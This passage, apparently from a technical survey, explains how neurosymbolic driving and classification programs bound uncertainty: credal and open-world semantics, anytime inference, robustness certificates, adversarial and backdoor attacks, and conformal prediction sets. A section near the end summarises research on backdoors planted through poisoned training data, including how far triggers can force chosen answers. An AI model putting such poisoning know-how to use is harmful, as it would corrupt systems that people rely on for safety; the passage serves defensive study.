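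Whether this range is a guarantee depends on where the weights come from. The percentages in the urn describe the actual balls, so the true share of blue balls must lie between the limits. A detector's confidence scores don't give this guarantee. Azzolini and colleagues warn that even carefully calibrated scores may not be interpretable as frequencies, and suggest estimating the weights from the confusion matrix of a test set.

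The paper's method for combining ranges can also give bounds that are much too wide. In one example, a conclusion holds if a ball from the first urn is blue or a ball from a second urn is orange, and the probability of orange is exactly 0.3. The paper divides this into three cases (only blue, only orange, and both) and adds their ranges to get 0.19 to 0.97. But the conclusion's probability cannot be below 0.3, because an orange ball is enough to make it true. Using two cases instead, "orange" and "blue but not orange", gives the exact range of 0.37 to 0.79.

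The paper includes a theorem that the choice of cases does not affect the result, but the proof assumes that the beliefs in an event and in its negation add up to 1. This assumption fails in the first urn, where the belief in "blue" is 0.1 and the belief in "not blue" is 0.3. Until the proof is repaired, two equivalent versions of a program are not guaranteed to give the same range.

### Rules with more than one solution

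A conclusion can have a range even if every fact probability is exact. Suppose the car meets another at a bridge with room for only one, and each may go if the other doesn't:

```
we_go   if not they_go and not must_stop
they_go if not we_go
```

In the worlds where `must_stop` is true, which have a total weight of 0.0494, only the other car goes. In the remaining worlds, the rules have two solutions, called stable models. Our car goes in the first and the other car goes in the second, and the rules do not determine which solution holds.

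The credal semantics allows the weight of each world to be divided among its stable models in any way. Cozman and Mauá (2017), in *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs*, show that the lowest and highest probabilities of a query are

$$\underline{P}(q) = \sum_{S:\; q \text{ in every model}} w(S), \qquad \overline{P}(q) = \sum_{S:\; q \text{ in some model}} w(S)$$

where $w(S)$ is the weight of the world with true facts $S$. *Optimal Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2026) uses the same definition. At the bridge, `we_go` has a probability between 0 and 0.9506, and `they_go` has one between 0.0494 and 1. The statement that at least one car goes has a probability of exactly 1, because it holds in every model.

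These ranges have the same structure as those in the urn example. The weight of 0.9506 is assigned to a pair of solutions, with no specified split between them, just as 60% of the balls are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Cozman and Mauá prove that the lower probabilities under the credal semantics are always belief functions.

Two common methods avoid a range. The first divides each world's weight equally among its models, which gives `we_go` a probability of 0.4753. NeurASP does this, and dPASP offers it as an option. The equal division is an added assumption, since nothing in the rules makes the two outcomes equally likely. The second method uses the well-founded semantics, which adds a third truth value, "undefined". At the bridge, `we_go` and `they_go` are then both undefined with probability 0.9506. The statement that at least one car goes is also undefined with that probability,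 even though it is true in both models.

Cozman and Mauá prefer the credal semantics because it gives the best bounds that follow from the stated rules, facts and probabilities alone. But it requires every world to have at least one stable model. The rules "headache if cold" and "cold if not headache", for example, have no stable model. If even one very improbable world contains such a contradiction, the program has no credal semantics, and no query has a range. The well-founded semantics would still give answers for the other worlds. A contradiction usually means the rules contain a mistake, so for a safety argument it may be better for the program to fail before anyone uses it.

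Finding the range also takes more computation than finding an ordinary query probability, because for each world a solver has to determine whether the query holds in every model and whether it holds in at least one.

Geh and colleagues use this semantics to combine two digit classifiers. Their rules require at least one classifier to be right, so there is one model when the classifiers agree and two when they disagree, one for each classifier being right. If we apply these rules to two pedestrian detectors that give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the lower probability of a pedestrian is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the upper is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Weighting the two models equally when the detectors disagree gives 0.55, the average of the two detectors' probabilities.

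In the test on 10,000 digits, choosing the digit with the highest upper probability was right for 89.99% of images, compared with 89.73% for equal weighting, a difference of 26 images. This does not show whether the ranges contained the true frequencies. The range for the pedestrian also depends on the rule that at least one detector is right, which fails if fog hides the person from both.

### Facts that perception did not report

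The closed-world assumption gives every unlisted fact a probability of 0. Open-world probabilistic databases instead let this probability range from 0 to a chosen limit λ. Friedman and Van den Broeck (2019), in *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases*, credit the idea to İsmail İlkan Ceylan and co-authors (2016). If a query contains no negation, adding facts cannot make it less probable, so its probability is lowest in the closed-world database and highest when every unlisted fact has probability λ.

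Suppose parked vans hide three zones beside the road. The program stops the car for a pedestrian in any of them, but the detector reports nothing about them. With λ = 0.01, the upper limit is

$$P(\texttt{must\_stop}) \le 1 - 0.9506 \times 0.99^3 \approx 0.0776$$

compared with 0.0494 under the closed-world assumption. The negation in `may_go` reverses the limits, so its probability lies between 0.9224 and 0.9506. These figures treat the added pedestrians as independent of one another and of the reported hazards. Without independence, the limit on `must_stop` is the sum of all the probabilities, 0.02 + 0.03 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.08, so this assumption matters little here.

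The range is guaranteed only if the frequency of unreported pedestrians is at most λ. An engineer can test this with a second camera that sees behind the vans, using only hidden zones where the detector reported nothing, because λ applies only to those. If 299 such zones, chosen at random, contain no pedestrian, the frequency is below 1% with 95% confidence. Even a correct λ covers only facts that the program can express.

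The upper limit becomes useless when there are many unreported facts. It is 0.65 for a hundred hidden zones and exceeds 0.99 for five hundred. Friedman and Van den Broeck therefore add a limit on the average probability. If the average probability of a pedestrian across the hundred zones is at most 0.001, the probabilities sum to at most 0.1. In the worst case, ten zones have a probability of 0.01 each and the others have 0, so the limit on `must_stop` falls from 0.65 to about 0.14.

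In an example from Friedman and Van den Broeck, a database of 500 people contains no one recorded as both a scientist and a resident of Springfield. The closed-world assumption gives the query "does a scientist live in Springfield?" a probability of 0, while the open-world upper limit is $1 - 10^{-191}$. That limit falls to 0.96 if scientists make up at most 5% of the people and residents of Springfield at most 0.5%. Computing the upper limit under such constraints means choosing which missing facts to add to maximise the query's probability. Friedman and Van den Broeck give an efficient algorithm for one class of queries, but show that the problem can be hard even for some queries that are easy on an ordinary probabilistic database.

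*Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) extends the idea to infinitely many missing facts. A fixed λ would not work there, so the suggested limits are the terms of a series with a finite sum. If the limits for successive zones are 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on, they add up to 0.02, and the probability of `must_stop` stays below 0.07 however many zones there are. An engineer would need a reason to believe the probabilities shrink this fast, such as more distant zones mattering less.

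### Bounds from unfinished inference

The last kind of range arises when there is too little time to compute the exact probability. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (Valentin, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes ApproxDPNL, an algorithm that maintains a lower and an upper bound on the query probability and can stop at any time. It starts with bounds of 0 and 1 and examines partial lists of facts, usually the most probable first. If the facts fixed so far make the query true, it adds their joint probability to the lower bound. If they make the query false, it subtracts that probability from the upper bound. If they don't settle the query, it fixes one more fact and continues.

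For `must_stop` in the example frame, the algorithm first considers "no red light", which leaves the query open. It divides this case according to whether there is a pedestrian and proceeds as follows:

| Case | Weight | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 1 |
| No red light, no pedestrian | 0.9506 | 0 | 0.0494 |
| No red light, pedestrian | 0.0294 | 0.0294 | 0.0494 |
| Red light | 0.02 | 0.0494 | 0.0494 |

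The first settled case already shows that the probability of `must_stop` is at most 0.0494. In the red-light case, we don't need to decide anything about the pedestrian, because a red light alone makes `must_stop` true.

The user can choose when to stop the algorithm. If it stops once the bounds differ by at most $\epsilon$, its estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the exact value. If it stops once the upper bound is at most $(1+\epsilon)^2$ times the lower one, the estimate $\sqrt{\text{lower} \times \text{upper}}$ is correct to within a factor of $1+\epsilon$. The second rule is more useful for small risks, since an error of 0.01 is acceptable for a probability of 0.5 but not for one of 0.001. Stopping at a time limit guarantees no particular accuracy, but both bounds remain valid. In that case, a safety argument should use the more pessimistic bound, not the estimate.

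Other approximations give weaker bounds. Scallop returns only a lower bound on the risk if a user sets it to keep just the most likely proof of `must_stop`, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* defines a mode of Praline, the language for correlated inputs, that returns a range whose limits are at most $\delta$ outside the exact ones.

Valentin and colleagues tested their algorithms on sums of handwritten numbers with up to four digits. DeepProbLog exceeded the six-hour limit on numbers with three or more digits. For four-digit numbers, the exact version of the new algorithm took 1.25 seconds of reasoning per training example and reached 82.6% accuracy. With a limit of 0.05 seconds, ApproxDPNL reached 83.5%, a difference well within the variation between runs. These results show that rough probabilities are good enough for training,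 but not how narrow the bounds were when the time ran out, which a guarantee would depend on.

The bounds are guaranteed to contain the value that the program would have computed with more time, but that value is itself wrong if the network's probabilities are wrong. To allow for both early stopping and wrong probabilities, the car can run the algorithm with the values in the fact ranges that make `may_go` least likely. With `red_light` at 0.05 and `pedestrian` at 0.10, the first settled case has a weight of 0.855, so `may_go` has at least this probability for every combination of values in the ranges.

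## Proving that small input changes cannot alter the conclusion

An engineer can estimate the range of a fact's probability from labelled frames or, for a different purpose, derive it from the network itself. The network's parameters are fixed after training, so software can calculate limits on its output for every image close to a given one, including images that no camera has recorded. This method, called robustness verification, addresses a weakness of neural networks: someone can often change the network's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Testing altered images can find such cases but cannot rule them out.

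Manginas and colleagues extended this kind of proof from single networks to networks joined to a logic program. For an image $x$ and a size $\varepsilon$, the aim is to find

$$\Bigl[\,\min_{x'} P(q \mid x'),\;\; \max_{x'} P(q \mid x')\,\Bigr] \quad \text{over all } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $P(q \mid x')$ is the query probability for the altered image $x'$. The condition on the right means that no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$.

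### From pixels to a bound on the conclusion

The method first compiles the rules into an arithmetic circuit and connects the networks' outputs to its leaves, which gives a single graph of calculations from the pixels to the query probability. Neural network software already supports the circuit's additions, subtractions and multiplications, so Manginas and colleagues could export the whole graph in ONNX, a standard file format for networks. They could then load it into auto_LiRPA, an existing verifier for ordinary networks, which processes the rules as extra layers.

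The verifier gives each pixel a range and applies interval arithmetic at every step. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes $2a - 3b$ from two pixels with values $a = 0.50$ and $b = 0.30$, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The unit's output is 0.10 for the original image. For the altered images it lies between $2 \times 0.49 - 3 \times 0.31 = 0.05$ and $2 \times 0.51 - 3 \times 0.29 = 0.15$. The next layer takes these ranges as input, and so on until the circuit returns a range for the conclusion.

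As with the circuit alone, this range is safe but may be too wide. If its lower end is above the required threshold, the engineer has a proof. If not, either some altered image changes the answer or the bounds are too loose to show that none does.

### Results for digits and road scenes

To measure the effect of loose bounds, Manginas and colleagues compared their method with a slower one that uses intervals for the network and an exact solver for the circuit. The task was to add several handwritten digits, read by a network with 98% accuracy. The table gives the share of sums that each method certified at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The last row is calculated by assuming that 95.2% of single digits can be certified, independently of one another.

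| Digits in the sum | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals throughout | 90.60% | 86.11% | 81.21% | 76.67% |
| Exact solver for the circuit | 90.60% | 86.17% | 81.33% | 78.31% |
| Expected from single digits | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.1% | 78.1% |

Most of the decline therefore comes from having more digits to certify. With five digits, the looser treatment of the rules lowers the result by only 1.6 percentage points. It affects the ranges more. The average range for the correct sum was 0.716 to 0.958 with intervals and 0.731 to 0.928 with the solver.

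The solver was much slower, even though it could use up to 1,024 processor threads and the interval method used one. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it did not finish any sum of five or six digits within 72 hours. Marabou, an exact verifier that could not handle the full system, took 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

The second test ran the paper's braking example on 3,143 frames from 22 dashcam videos. The detection network was 97.2% accurate, and the network that chooses the action was 96.3% accurate. The rules require the car either to brake or to accelerate, and to brake if there is a red light or a car in front. A frame counts as certified if the probability that the outputs obey these rules stays above 0.5 for every permitted change to the input.

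| Largest change per pixel ($\varepsilon$) | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames certified | 96.82% | 92.68% | 82.64% | 6.21% | 0% |

The revised paper, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), keeps these figures and makes the hardness result more precise by showing that a yes-or-no version of the exact problem is NP^PP-complete.

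These changes are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an 8-bit camera records brightness in steps of about 0.004. The largest $\varepsilon$ in the road test is a quarter of one step, so the certified range around a recorded image contains no other image that the camera could have recorded. The certificates may cover small numerical differences, such as those from resizing an image, but not a visible change in the scene.

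The 0% at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ may reflect loose bounds rather than harmful changes of that size. Manginas and colleagues expect that training the networks to be easy to verify would let the method certify much larger changes. Another option is to replace the full proof with a probabilistic guarantee. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari and colleagues (2025) obtained certificates up to 3.31 times as large as those from related work, with at least 99% confidence. Even a gain of that size would leave most of the road certificates far below one brightness step.

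### What the certificate covers

The road certificate concerns the system's own probability that its outputs obey the rules. It does not show that the system saw the light correctly. Suppose the light is red, but the detector gives it a probability of only 0.02 and gives a car in front 0.03, while the other network gives accelerating 0.95. The probability that the rules hold is then

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.98 \times 0.97 \approx 0.953$$

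If this value stays above 0.5 for all nearby inputs, the verifier certifies the frame, even though the car is about to run a red light. The two networks' outputs are consistent with each other and with the rules, and the calculation does not use the true colour of the light. As with the person at the night crossing, the proof shows that small input changes cannot alter the conclusion, but not that the conclusion is correct.

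A lower bound just above 0.5 allows the probability of a rule violation to be almost one half, which is far too high for driving. The same method works with a stricter threshold, such as a lower bound of 0.95 for `may_go`, but fewer frames would pass.

Each certificate also covers only one image and slightly changed versions of it. The 96.82% figure is for the test frames, and a car would have to run the verifier again to certify each new frame. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per frame on a large server, while a camera recording 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 0.033 seconds.

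Fog changes most pixels by far more than $\varepsilon$, and a fallen tree is also a large change to an image of an empty road. Marzari and colleagues note that formal verification gives no meaningful information about changes larger than the certified size. For such changes, the engineer has to go back to labelled frames.

### Earlier certificates for sensing and reasoning

Earlier work certified perception and reasoning together using Markov logic instead of a logic program. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, split the proof into two parts. Existing methods for single networks compute limits on how far each network's probability can move when the image changes. A second calculation uses those limits to bound how far the final probability can move. They proved that this second calculation is in general at least as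 hard as computing the probabilities themselves. When exact inference is feasible, however, they derived certificates efficiently for Markov logic networks and one family of Bayesian networks.

The rules in these systems can correct a network that an attacker has fooled. Take the rule "a panda is furry", and suppose it makes every world that satisfies it 20 times as likely, relative to the worlds that violate it. In a picture of a dolphin, an attacker raises the probability of "panda" to 0.7, but another network still gives "furry" only 0.05. The weights of the four possible worlds are:

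| Panda | Furry | Weight from the networks | Weight with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| true | false | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| false | true | 0.015 | 0.30 |
| false | false | 0.285 | 5.70 |

Dividing by the total gives "panda" a probability of 1.365/7.365, or about 0.19, so the attack fails. But the same rule also lets an attacker change the probability of "panda" through the "furry" network. Suppose both networks output 0.9 for a picture of a real panda. If the attacker lowers only "furry" to 0.05, the probability of "panda" falls from 0.89 to about 0.47, even though the panda network still outputs 0.9. Teso described the effect of an attack spreading in the same way with digits, and concluded that making one network robust is not enough when rules connect it to others.

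Yang and colleagues found a stronger correcting effect in their experiments. On pictures of primates, with rules about which species belong to which group, they report certified robustness above 50% when an attacker could alter the input to half of the networks. On stock news, certified robustness was close to 100% even with every network under attack, as long as the attack changed no network's confidence by more than 0.5.

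Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, certified a similar system by randomized smoothing, which treats the networks and rules together as one classifier. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, no change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

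can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is about 1.16. In practice the system estimates $p_A$ from a limited number of noisy copies, so the radius holds at a chosen confidence level. The proof applies to the majority vote, not to a single run on the original image.

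Exact inference in Markov logic would have been too slow for this, so Zhang and colleagues trained another network to approximate it. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which the answer is both right and provably stable.

| Task | Allowed change | Best earlier method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal photographs | 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Images of words | 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
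| Traffic signs | 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 features | 22.6% | 54.5% |

Unlike the road certificates, certified accuracy requires answers on the test set to be correct as well as stable. The permitted changes are still small for an image. In a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of 2.0 spread evenly alters each value by about 0.005, slightly more than one step of an 8-bit camera.

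Rules helped most with words, where knowing some letters eliminates many possibilities for the others. They added little for traffic signs, which the earlier method already handled well. Zhang and colleagues found that adding more networks without rules did not bring similar gains.

### How far an attack can move a probabilistic circuit

Neural Probabilistic Circuits, which infer the type of a traffic sign from attributes such as its colour and shape, allow a simpler bound. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, proved that

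$$\Delta \le \sum_k \Delta_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the largest shift that an attack of a given size can cause in attribute $k$'s distribution, measured by total variation distance and averaged over images. $\Delta$ is the corresponding shift in the conclusion. The proof assumes that the attributes are independent given the image.

The upper bound depends only on the attribute network, so Chen and Zhao conclude that the circuit has no effect on robustness. This claim is too strong. The bound shows that the circuit can't make the shift in the conclusion larger than the sum of the shifts in the attributes, but that sum grows with the number of attributes. If an attack can shift each of five attributes by 0.1, the conclusion may move by up to 0.5. The actual shift also depends on the rules, since some of them mask errors.

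Their improved version, RNPC, uses the differences between valid combinations of attributes. A no-entry sign is red and round with a slash. If an attack makes the network read it as blue, the result matches no real sign, but RNPC still counts it towards the no-entry sign because only one attribute differs. When any two classes differ in at least $d$ attributes, RNPC can correct up to $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ wrong attributes.

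Without an attack, both the original system and RNPC were above 99% accurate on sums of five digits. An attack that could change each pixel by 0.11 reduced the original system's accuracy to below 40%, while RNPC stayed above 80%. But Chen and Zhao had restricted the data to combinations that differ in all five digits. In ordinary addition, changing one digit always gives another valid combination with a different sum, so RNPC has no gap to use. The driving program has no gap either, because an empty road and a road with one pedestrian differ in a single fact.

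The advantage also shrank on traffic signs. The network had learned to use one attribute as a clue to another, for instance a diamond shape as a clue to the colour white, so an attack on one attribute damaged several. Training on attacked images reduced this effect.

Robustness alone is a poor goal, as one setting in the digit experiment shows. When the researchers let RNPC tolerate five wrong digits out of five, every combination counted towards every class. The output then no longer depended on the image, so no attack could change it, and accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack.

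### Attacks on systems with and without rules

Advocates of neurosymbolic systems often claim that rules make perception harder to fool. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. They built Scallop systems and ordinary networks with the same perception layers, then attacked both using full knowledge of how they worked. The attack success rate is the share of the original accuracy lost to the attack. The figures for Scallop use the three most likely proofs.

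| Task | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, Scallop | Attack success, network | Attack success, Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% |
| How many of five digits are 3 or 4? | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Leaves | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
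| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| Are two dots connected? (Pathfinder) | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% |

The counting task gives the clearest evidence in favour of rules, because both systems were almost equally accurate before the attack. The five-digit sum is a less fair comparison, because the ordinary network had barely learned the task. In both tasks, the rules specify exactly how the answer follows from the digits. The ordinary network has to learn this from examples, so an attacker has more to exploit.

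For leaves and spoken words, the rules made the system easier to fool. On CIFAR-10, both systems lost nearly all their accuracy under attack. The paper states that the ordinary network remained more accurate, but its figures show about 2% for the network and 4% for this version of Scallop.

In Pathfinder, the Scallop system had learned a reasoning shortcut. It was supposed to mark the dots and the lines between them, but instead it switched a single dot on or off in a fixed part of the image and used that as its answer. Richards and colleagues saw this by plotting the facts, and they link the shortcut to the higher attack success. The link is plausible, but one task isn't enough to establish it, and the leaf and speech systems were also more vulnerable even though they had no reported shortcut.

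They also tested common disturbances such as fog, blur and rotation, which certificates for tiny changes do not cover. Under these disturbances, Scallop lost 20% of its accuracy on sums of two digits and 48% on sums of five, while the ordinary network lost 38% and 58%.

### Backdoors in the training data

An attacker who can tamper with training data may plant a backdoor, so that the system behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepProbLog with ordinary networks on four tasks under four kinds of backdoor. In most of the tasks, the program combines what the network reads from an image with a known value that the attacker can't change. For example, it might multiply a handwritten digit by a given number.

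This limits which answers an attacker can force. Let $z$ be the network's reading, $c$ the known value and $r(z, c)$ the program's answer. If the trigger always produces the same reading, the attack can force a target answer $t$ in at most this share of cases:

$$\max_z \; P_c\bigl(r(z, c) = t\bigr)$$

Corallo and colleagues call this the target's reachability. A target of 0 has a reachability of 1 because reading the digit as 0 makes every product 0. A target of 13 has a reachability of 0 because no two digits multiply to 13. For a target of 24, each reading that can produce it works with only one of the ten possible known numbers.

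| Target | Reachability | Average attack success against DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| Product is 0 | 100% | 76.6% |
| Product is 24 | 10.2% | 7.3% |
| Product is 13 | 0% | 0% |
| Sum is 9 | 10.5% | 9.9% |
| Clothing item is a bag | 81.2% | 74.6% |
| Car drives forward | 100% | 68.4% |
| Car drives forward and stops | 0% | 0% |

The averages include one kind of backdoor that failed against both systems on the digit tasks. The other three forced a product of 0 in 91% to almost 100% of cases. Against ordinary networks, these three forced the impossible product 13 in 60% to 89% of cases. All four kinds made ordinary networks produce the contradictory driving command in 42% to almost 100% of cases.

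So the rules completely block impossible answers, but this does little to protect the driving program. It can never conclude `must_stop` and `may_go` together, but an attacker would only want `may_go`. The program concludes `may_go` whenever the network detects no hazards, so the reachability of `may_go` is 1.

Rules help less when the attacker will accept any wrong answer. On addition, one kind of backdoor succeeded 98.4% of the time against the ordinary network and 92.6% against DeepProbLog. On driving, the figures were 94.6% and 95.7%. Multiplication was the main exception, with success falling from 83.3% to 0.6% for one kind of backdoor. These attacks tried to raise each answer by one. Misreading the digit as one higher always raises a sum by one, but a product can rise by exactly one only if the known number is 1.

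The rules did not stop the network from learning the trigger. Its internal representation still separated images with the trigger from the rest, even when the attack on the final answer failed. Reusing such a network with different rules could therefore bring the backdoor back. Tests on clean images would not reveal it, because DeepProbLog still got more than 98% of clean sums right in the targeted experiments. A certificate for small pixel changes would not rule it out either, since a trigger can change some pixels by more than $\varepsilon$.

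The attackers in this study could change only the images and the final answers in the training data. Corallo and colleagues point out that someone who could also change the labels for individual facts might teach the network false facts that are consistent with the rules. They suggest adding trusted information from outside the image to reduce what an attacker can reach. For example, the traffic light could send its state to the car over a secure radio link, and the program could require a green signal before it concludes `may_go`. If the light is green half the time, the reachability of `may_go` falls from 1 to 0.5. The car would still rely on the camera to detect a pedestrian who steps out while the light is green.

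## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible readings, such as {3, 8} for an untidy digit, and guarantees that over many images the set contains the right reading at a chosen minimum rate, such as 90% of the time. Statisticians call this rate the coverage. A robustness certificate, by contrast, applies to one image and does not show that the conclusion about it is true. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that conformal prediction needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data, so it works even for a network whose probabilities are badly calibrated.

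### From scores to sets

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard procedure. It starts with a trained network and $n$ labelled examples that the network did not see in training, the calibration data. Each example gets a score, usually 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right label, so a high score means a bad mistake. The engineer chooses an error level $\varepsilon$, sorts the scores, and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$. For a new input $x$, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold:

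$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x, y) \le \hat q \,\}$$

With 99 calibration images and an error level of 10%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, the set contains every digit to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.30. An image with probabilities of 0.55 for 3 and 0.40 for 8 gets the set {3, 8}, and an image with 0.97 for 5 gets {5}.

The guarantee is that the true label $y^*$ of a new input lies in the set with probability

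$$P(y^* \in C(x)) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The guarantee follows from ranking the new image's true score together with the 99 calibration scores. If all 100 images come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is at most $\hat q$. This argument does not depend on how the network computes its probabilities, so the guarantee also holds for a poor network, but the sets are larger. If the network's scores were random noise, the sets would be random samples of labels, just large enough to reach 90%.

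A lower error level requires more calibration data. An error level of 1% requires at least 99 examples, because with fewer examples, $k$ exceeds $n$ and the prediction set has to include every label.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 examples, the coverage an engineer gets has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 13* (2024) uses a stricter guarantee, which states how confident the engineer can be that the coverage reaches its target. For example, if the threshold is the highest score among 299 examples, the engineer can be 95% confident that the coverage is at least 99%, just as 299 error-free test frames give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

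A set can also be empty. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) interprets a single label as confidence, several labels as ambiguity, and an empty set as a rejection of the input, for example because of noise or a change in the data. But an empty set can also result from a high error level. Bortolotti and colleagues report that DeepProbLog got 98% of digit sums right on its own. With an error level of 10%, its prediction sets contained 0.90 sums on average and included the correct sum 90% of the time. Roughly a tenth of the sets were empty, and most of the discarded sums were correct.

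Angelopoulos and Bates describe another score that avoids empty sets. The method adds labels from the most to the least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold, and always keeps at least one. It also addresses a weakness of the simpler score, which tends to cover hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy groups more often than necessary.

### Passing sets through the rules

The program runs once for each combination of one fact from each set, and collects the conclusions into a set. For example, the digit sets {3, 8} and {5} allow 3 + 5 and 8 + 5, so the set of sums is {8, 13}.

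Write $\Gamma(x)$ for the set of fact lists and $r(\Gamma(x))$ for the conclusions that follow from them. If the rules are deductively sound, the true facts $\alpha(x)$ lead to the true conclusion $o(x)$. Whenever the fact set contains the true list, the conclusion set therefore contains the true conclusion, and

$$P\bigl(o(x) \in r(\Gamma(x))\bigr) \ge P\bigl(\alpha(x) \in \Gamma(x)\bigr) \ge 1 - \varepsilon_F$$

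where $\varepsilon_F$ is the error level of the fact set. The coverage of the conclusion can be higher than that of the facts, because a wrong list may still lead to the right conclusion.

Some uncertainty about the facts does not affect the program's conclusion. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that counts the handwritten amounts above 5 in a ledger. The prediction sets for four digits are {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. Both possible values of the third digit are above 5, so the count is 2 or 3 depending only on the second digit. In the driving program, if the set for `red_light` is {true} and the set for `pedestrian` is {true, false}, the only possible conclusion is `must_stop`. If the set for `red_light` is {false} instead, both conclusions remain possible.

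The guarantee requires the fact set to contain the complete true list, which becomes harder as the number of facts grows. The error levels of the facts add up, as they do for confidence intervals. For 90% joint coverage over 20 facts, each fact can have an error level of only 10%/20 = 0.5%, so it needs 99.5% coverage. Assuming independent errors barely helps, since each fact would still need coverage of $0.9^{1/20}$, or 99.47%.

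At 99.5% coverage, each fact needs at least 199 labelled examples, and its prediction sets become larger because the worst-scored examples determine the threshold. Larger sets also multiply the number of label combinations. Barnaby and colleagues note that five images with four possible labels each give 1,024 cases.

The facts can have different error levels. The University of Pennsylvania lecture describes a system that first searches for a relevant passage and then answers a question from it. The error levels of the two steps add up to a total, and the method chooses the split that gives the smallest average sets on a separate batch of data. In the driving program, an engineer who allows a total error level of 1% might assign 0.2% to `red_light` and 0.8% to `pedestrian` if traffic lights are easier to recognise.

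### Calibrating the facts, the conclusion or both

Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction*, developed a general method for passing prediction sets through programs. To avoid listing every combination, they use abstract interpretation, which runs a program on simplified descriptions of many values at once. For example, the set {3, 8} becomes the range "3 to 8", and adding 5 gives "8 to 13". This range contains the true sum whenever the original sets contain the true digits, but it also includes 9 to 12, which no combination can produce. As with interval arithmetic on probabilities, the result is safe but may be too wide.

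The method also handles lists, such as the objects that a detector finds in a photograph. It is compositional: an engineer can calibrate each network separately and combine the sets afterwards, so the fact sets stay valid when the rules change. If the whole program is known in advance, the engineer can also calibrate intermediate results, which removes some of the sets' excess width. Ramalingam and colleagues tested the method on programs that take handwritten digits or everyday photographs as input. It met its coverage guarantee, and they describe the sets as reasonably sized.

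A simpler approach treats the networks and the rules as one model and calibrates only its conclusions. Bortolotti and colleagues place the techniques proposed in *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) in this group. Direct calibration needs no labelled facts and, like a direct test of `may_go`, does not depend on the rules being sound. But the sets give no information about the facts, and the engineer has to calibrate again after every change to the rules.

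Bortolotti and colleagues compared these approaches on chest X-rays. The network predicts whether each of four findings is present, including a fracture and a collapsed lung, and a rule written for the experiment assigns one of five severity levels based on the number of findings. They set a 90% coverage target for every method.

| Method | Average number of severity levels in the set | Coverage |
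|---|---|---|
| Pass the fact sets through the rules | 3.19 | 98% |
| Calibrate the conclusion directly | 1.63 | 89% |
| Keep only conclusions found by both | 1.60 | 88% |

The first method exceeds its coverage target, but its prediction sets include more than three of the five levels, so a doctor would learn little from them. Direct calibration gives sets half as large. The third method, which Ramalingam and colleagues also proposed, improves only slightly on direct calibration.

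### Revising facts and conclusions against each other

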